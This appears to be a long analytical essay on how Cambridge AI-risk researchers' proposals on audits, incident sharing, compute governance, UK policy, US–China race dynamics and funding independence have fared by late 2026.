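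Avin and colleagues left open whether companies or governments should pay auditors. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted that free access can create a similar problem, because researchers may fear losing it if they report unflattering results. The report suggested that a neutral board could decide who gets early access. A developer can also keep control over what researchers publish. Under their agreement with OpenAI, its GPT-2 partners had to send it their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher and needed its approval to publish, although OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Audits also achieve little if companies face no consequences for failing them.

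Incident sharing means that developers tell each other, or a central body, when their systems cause harm. If one company's customer-service agent leaks private data, others with similar agents could fix theirs before the same thing happens. But reporting the leak embarrasses the company and helps its competitors, so each company has a reason to stay quiet. Avin and colleagues suggested anonymous reports to a trusted third party until the law required reporting. They did not say who would fund this third party, and a detailed account of a failure may still reveal which company it came from. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, was already trying out a public database of incidents, drawn from news and developers' own reports.

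### Practice in 2026

Some of these proposals are now routine. Large developers use red teams to test major models before release, and most of them sell access to their best models without handing over copies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards.

Other proposals have at least partly become law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and report serious incidents. California passed an incident-reporting law for large AI developers in 2025. But these reports go mainly to authorities, so they may not help other developers avoid the same mistake. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still called for a dedicated organisation through which AI companies could share incidents, including near misses. Ovadya and Whittlestone had pointed to such organisations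 in computer security in 2019.

Independent audits remain patchy. The AI Act requires outside assessment of only some high-risk systems. In the United States, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. These reviews have the consequences that Avin and colleagues wanted audits to have, but because they are secret, they give the public little basis for trusting a developer.

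It is hard to show that the Cambridge papers caused any of this. Red teaming and bounties were already common in computer security, so AI companies could have borrowed them directly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eight months before the *Science* paper, which cited the proposal as an example of regulation using such mechanisms. The 2020 report came out early enough to influence the proposal, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

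### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

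When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, the maker can usually fix it before the details come out. Here the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so banks, governments and websites have to replace the encryption itself, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years from now to the first half of 2027.

The decision resembles the choices that Ovadya and Whittlestone described. The government learned of the weaknesses early, while the public learned months later that they existed, but not how to exploit them. This may still help attackers, who now know there is something to find. But without a warning, other organisations would have had less reason to hurry. The companies cited best practice in cryptography to defend their testing and did not mention the Cambridge work, so the resemblance is not evidence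 that it influenced them.

Anthropic made a different choice about its results on lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of post-quantum encryption, and published them on 30 November. The results included a new quantum attack on some versions of lattice cryptography. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, judged that the attack would need astronomical computing resources to threaten systems now in use. Publishing it therefore gave attackers little immediate help and let other cryptographers examine it.

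*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. The article appeared the day before the joint statement, which cited it. Goldwasser argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

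VandeHei reported that the US government asked the companies to pause this work, although it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results and use them to break encryption.

The case for a pause depends largely on how soon others would find the same weaknesses on their own. A pause would mainly delay defenders if others would find them within months, but stolen results could help others a great deal if they would otherwise need years. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a short period, which suggests that others could too, but both have unusually capable models.

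The joint statement is also hard to verify. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they withhold the dates that would let outsiders check this. Most cryptographers can't judge for themselves whether the threat is immediate. US authorities agreed that there was no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has its own interests in what becomes public. The companies mention no review by independent cryptographers. The vetted sharing that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 could let them examine the findings in confidence and report whether the companies' description is fair.

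## What did the researchers advise governments to do, and what came of it?

The Cambridge researchers advised governments to check powerful AI models, to track the chips that developers use to train them, and not to treat AI as a race against China. The UK government took on one of the researchers to help run a grants programme. But the UK still has no law on frontier AI, and few government decisions clearly trace to the researchers' advice.

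### Evidence to Parliament

Being consulted does not show that a centre changed a decision. A parliamentary committee may publish a centre's evidence and ignore it, or recommend what the centre wanted because many other witnesses wanted it too. Better evidence of influence would be a minister who credits the centre's advice, or a policy that changed soon after the advice, with no likelier explanation.

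CSER gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI, which sat in 2017 and 2018. In its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), the committee recommended that public funders support AI research only if applicants showed how their work might be misused and what they would do to prevent it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had called for similar caution two months earlier. By then, however, the committee had almost finished its work, and it had received more than 200 written submissions. The committee also concluded that general AI regulation would be premature.

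CSER had a more direct route into Parliament through its co-founder Martin Rees, a member of the Lords. He sat on a committee on extreme risks that reported in December 2021, so he could help write its recommendations. But ministers did not have to follow them. In 2022 the government chose a light-touch approach, in which existing regulators would oversee uses of AI in their own fields and nobody would regulate the models themselves.

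### Bletchley and the company scores

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. CSER's contribution to the preparations is hard to establish. Days before the summit, the government published a list of 42 good practices for AI companies. According to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government had worked on the list with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, but that description is too general to credit any one centre.

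Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group led from CFI, used the list of 42 practices to judge six companies' safety policies. The companies had published them on 27 October at the technology secretary's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people checked each score. A company got two points for each practice it met, one if it might have met it and none if it failed, so the maximum was 84.

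| Company | Score | Where it lost most points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published plan for adding safeguards as models improve |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished plan |
| OpenAI | 74% | Plan still unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Sharing information and allowing outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Securing its models and preventing misuse |

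The reviewers summarised this as no company meeting more than 82% of best practices, but the scores include partial credit for practices a company only possibly met. Anthropic could have scored its 82% by clearly meeting only 27 practices (64%) and possibly meeting the other 15. The method also gives every practice equal weight, and it scores what a company wrote, which may differ from what it does. For example, Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data.

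Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, judged the same policies more harshly. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he said that none was close to adequate and criticised the government's list for leaving out independent risk assessments.

At the time of the review, only Anthropic had published a plan for adding safeguards as its models became more powerful. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The review may have added some pressure, but a more likely cause is the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where governments got sixteen companies to promise to publish such plans.

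Belfield later co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) with a group including two Google DeepMind employees and several Chinese scholars. They recommended that these summits keep their focus on the most advanced AI and gain a small permanent staff. But India, the next host after Paris, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave it a much broader agenda, including economic development and access to AI.

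### AISI and the missing law

Shahar Avin had the clearest role inside government. At the Seoul summit, the UK announced an £8.5 million programme of research on protecting society from AI risks, to be led by Avin and Christopher Summerfield, AISI's research director. The role gave Avin a say in which research the government funded, but no authority over AI companies.

AISI has little authority over AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but note that it can't compel companies to share their models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including that developers have no general duty to report incidents and that the government has no power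 to halt a dangerous release.

Ministers have sent mixed signals about filling these gaps. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. Soon afterwards he said the UK had effectively banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer interviewed for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but this does not amount to a ban on training.

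In October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on frontier AI and any legal duty to let outsiders test models before release. He feared that companies would respond by withholding their best models from Britain, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access to American models.

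This risk is real, since Meta held back some models from the European Union in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But AISI's current access is also insecure, because a company can end it whenever cooperation becomes inconvenient. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called for regulation in 2023, but ministers have not yet followed that advice.

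The government puts more hope in an international agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead to a global code on AI. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) sees the presidency as a chance to secure protections against losing control of AI, but only with American and Chinese support.

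### Why chips are easier to govern

A regulator who wants to know who is building powerful AI could look at any of its three technical ingredients: data, algorithms or compute. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them in seconds and send them abroad unnoticed, but compute depends on physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that this makes compute a good place for governments to act. Belfield was one of the report's eight primary authors, and Avin was among the other eleven.

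Large training projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips, since a chip that one company has is unavailable to another. They can also count chips and estimate how much computing those chips can do. For instance, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second need about 289 days to do 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 need about 29 days. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

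Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. The first is to make AI development more visible, by requiring developers and cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. The second is to change how computing power is allocated, for example to give academics more of it or to slow AI progress as a whole. The third is to enforce rules. Chips might be designed so that they cannot join a large cluster without permission, or several parties might each hold part of the authorisation for a risky training run, so that none could start it alone.

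The authors did not endorse all these measures and disagreed about which were desirable. Some of the measures existed only as research ideas. The authors also warned that monitoring could expose private data or commercial secrets, that control over chips could concentrate power in a few governments or companies, and that countries cut off from chips might smuggle them or build their own supply chains. They added that some specialised models are dangerous even though they need little compute, and that as algorithms and hardware improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer chips.

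To limit the harm the controls could do, the report recommended exempting small-scale computing, protecting privacy, reviewing the controls regularly and using them only where waiting for harm to happen would be unacceptable.

Governments had already adopted some of these ideas when the report came out in February 2024. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for their AI Act in December 2023. The report cannot have caused any of these decisions, but it gave officials a fuller account of the reasons for them and their risks.

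### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a rule covering only models above that threshold would miss them. The American order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the same threshold, and California uses it in its frontier AI law.

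Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, when many more developers could afford it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but then they would also have to examine many harmless models.

Kaplan's figures do less to weaken the case for tracking who owns large numbers of chips. Researchers need compute to try out new algorithms as well as to train the final model, and Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government that limited a company's chips might therefore also slow its algorithmic progress. So his evidence counts mainly against judging a model's danger by the size of its training run. Sastry and colleagues had anticipated the problem, but thresholds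 have become outdated faster than a reader of their report might have expected.

One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, Kaplan objected that this measure misses what models learn afterwards and that developers could manipulate it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 was better at difficult reasoning. A cap on this measure could also push companies to do more later training, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid some of these problems, but they require access to models, which AISI cannot compel.

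### Is there an AI race?

Countries, like companies, can race each other to build AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave, then CFI's director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about such a race, running one and winning one. Talk of a race can make governments treat caution as weakness and so start a real one. A real race encourages developers to neglect safety and could lead to conflict. The winner, whether a company or a state, may hold enormous power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project rather than a race.

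In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the claim that the United States and China were racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything. He argued that American companies and commentators had promoted this story with little evidence that the Chinese government shared the goal. Chinese policy had focused more on using AI throughout the economy. He feared that the story would become true if Beijing believed it, and that companies were using it to resist regulation.

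Many American officials and executives disagree, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI strategy. Their argument could hold even if China's leaders have not been racing all along. Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that anyone can download, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as a goal. Anthropic has also caught hackers it linked to the Chinese state using its models to spy. If better AI brings an advantage in hacking and war, an American pause could give that advantage to an authoritarian government without making anyone safer.

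These facts weaken the claim that the race is a fiction more than they weaken the 2018 paper, because a rushed system may be dangerous even if a rival's ambition is real. The best response then depends on how long a lead would last and whether each country could check that the other had slowed down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he put the chances of that happening at "very low" but thought it worth trying.

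In *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (2025), Turobov, a Cambridge researcher outside CSER, found that nine years of G20 documents took a consistently cooperative approach to AI. This is some evidence of cooperation, but diplomats write such documents so that every member can sign them, and a country can sign one while still taking part in an AI arms race.

### Playing out the race

Avin has studied the same problem through a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. In each round, they divide their resources among uses such as safety and building more powerful AI, and they can negotiate, spy on each other or attack each other's systems. Facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues,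 draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

Races tended to make these simulated worlds less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. A team with poor cybersecurity could lose its lead when rivals stole its work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

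The rules explain some of this. The designers assume that AI could soon transform the world, that safety work takes resources away from progress, and that neglecting safety can end in catastrophe. Under those assumptions, an unrestrained race is bound to look dangerous. If safety work also made products more reliable and easier to sell, the same players might compete to be safest. The 43 games are therefore not observations of how real governments behave, and the facilitators' recollections are not a controlled experiment.

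The players' choices are more informative where the rules left them free, as they did with signing treaties and cheating on them. But an official who breaks a treaty in an afternoon's game doesn't risk sanctions, war or a lost career. The exercise is best at showing participants how a reasonable move can provoke a bad response. To test its findings, the designers could run many games with different assumptions about the cost of safety.

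### Working with Chinese researchers

Ó hÉigeartaigh has tried to put the case for cooperation into practice. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), he, Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people often suppose. They also argued that countries can cooperate without sharing all their values. For example, countries might agree on how to test a medical AI system while disagreeing about privacy.

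Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh now lead the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event begun by the Chinese government. The conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) proposed a system centred on the United Nations and criticised export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, had listed the ability to withhold chips as one of the advantages of governing compute.

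The programme's next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), was more practical. Written for the World Internet Conference and published in November, it assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most had set up institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report called for safety tests that countries could compare, shared ways of checking companies' commitments, and joint responses to incidents. It treated misuse as one of the most pressing present concerns, and found that the conditions that might trigger existential risks were still poorly understood.

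Its definition of frontier AI is based on what systems can do and includes no compute threshold, which fits Kaplan's evidence. But it leaves out military AI, where China and the United States have the most reason to distrust each other.

It is also unclear how much of either report reflects Ó hÉigeartaigh's own views. He was a co-leader, but the named writing groups came from Chinese institutions and the conference, and the 2026 writers stated that their conclusions did not represent any individual's position. His involvement keeps researchers in Britain and China in contact. It also puts a British academic's name on a project with close links to the Chinese state, which matters if readers attribute the 2025 report's criticism of export controls to him.

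### Money and independence

Jaan Tallinn helped to found CSER and gave it early funding. He also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his stake is now reportedly worth about $18 billion, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026). He therefore has a large financial interest in a company that CSER's researchers study. The 2023 review of safety policies ranked Anthropic first and did not mention this connection. The reviewers did publish their reasons and the full spreadsheet, so that readers could change the scores and see the effect.

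Semafor reported in 2023 that Tallinn had invested in AI companies to steer them towards safety and thought this strategy had failed. In December 2026 he called for a halt to AI training, which an investor who cared only about returns probably wouldn't want. But as Dina reported, he would let people keep using existing models, so Anthropic could go on selling Claude. Some critics suspect more generally that the largest developers call for rules to protect their lead.

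Company employees also help to write the research. Five of the 19 authors of the compute report worked at OpenAI, including its first author. Insiders know how companies use their chips, which outsiders would struggle to find out. The report states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or an employer's endorsement, but readers can't tell from this whether the authors softened or dropped ideas that their employers would have disliked. OpenAI's interests are mixed, since strict reporting rules would burden it but rules that kept new competitors from getting chips would help it.

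Carla Zoe Cremer and CSER researcher Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a narrow group with unusual moral views had too much influence over the study of existential risk. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic decisions. In a post about the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it because they feared donors would withdraw support. She wanted the field to depend less on technology billionaires and on effective altruism, the movement behind much of its funding.

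Some members of the movement replied that reviewers had objected to the quality of the paper's arguments, not to its criticism of donors. In 2022 organisers in the movement also offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its ideas, but the same people still controlled the money. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its largest donors within days. Kemp kept his connection with CSER after the paper came out, though a junior researcher on a short contract might have found the same risk harder to take.
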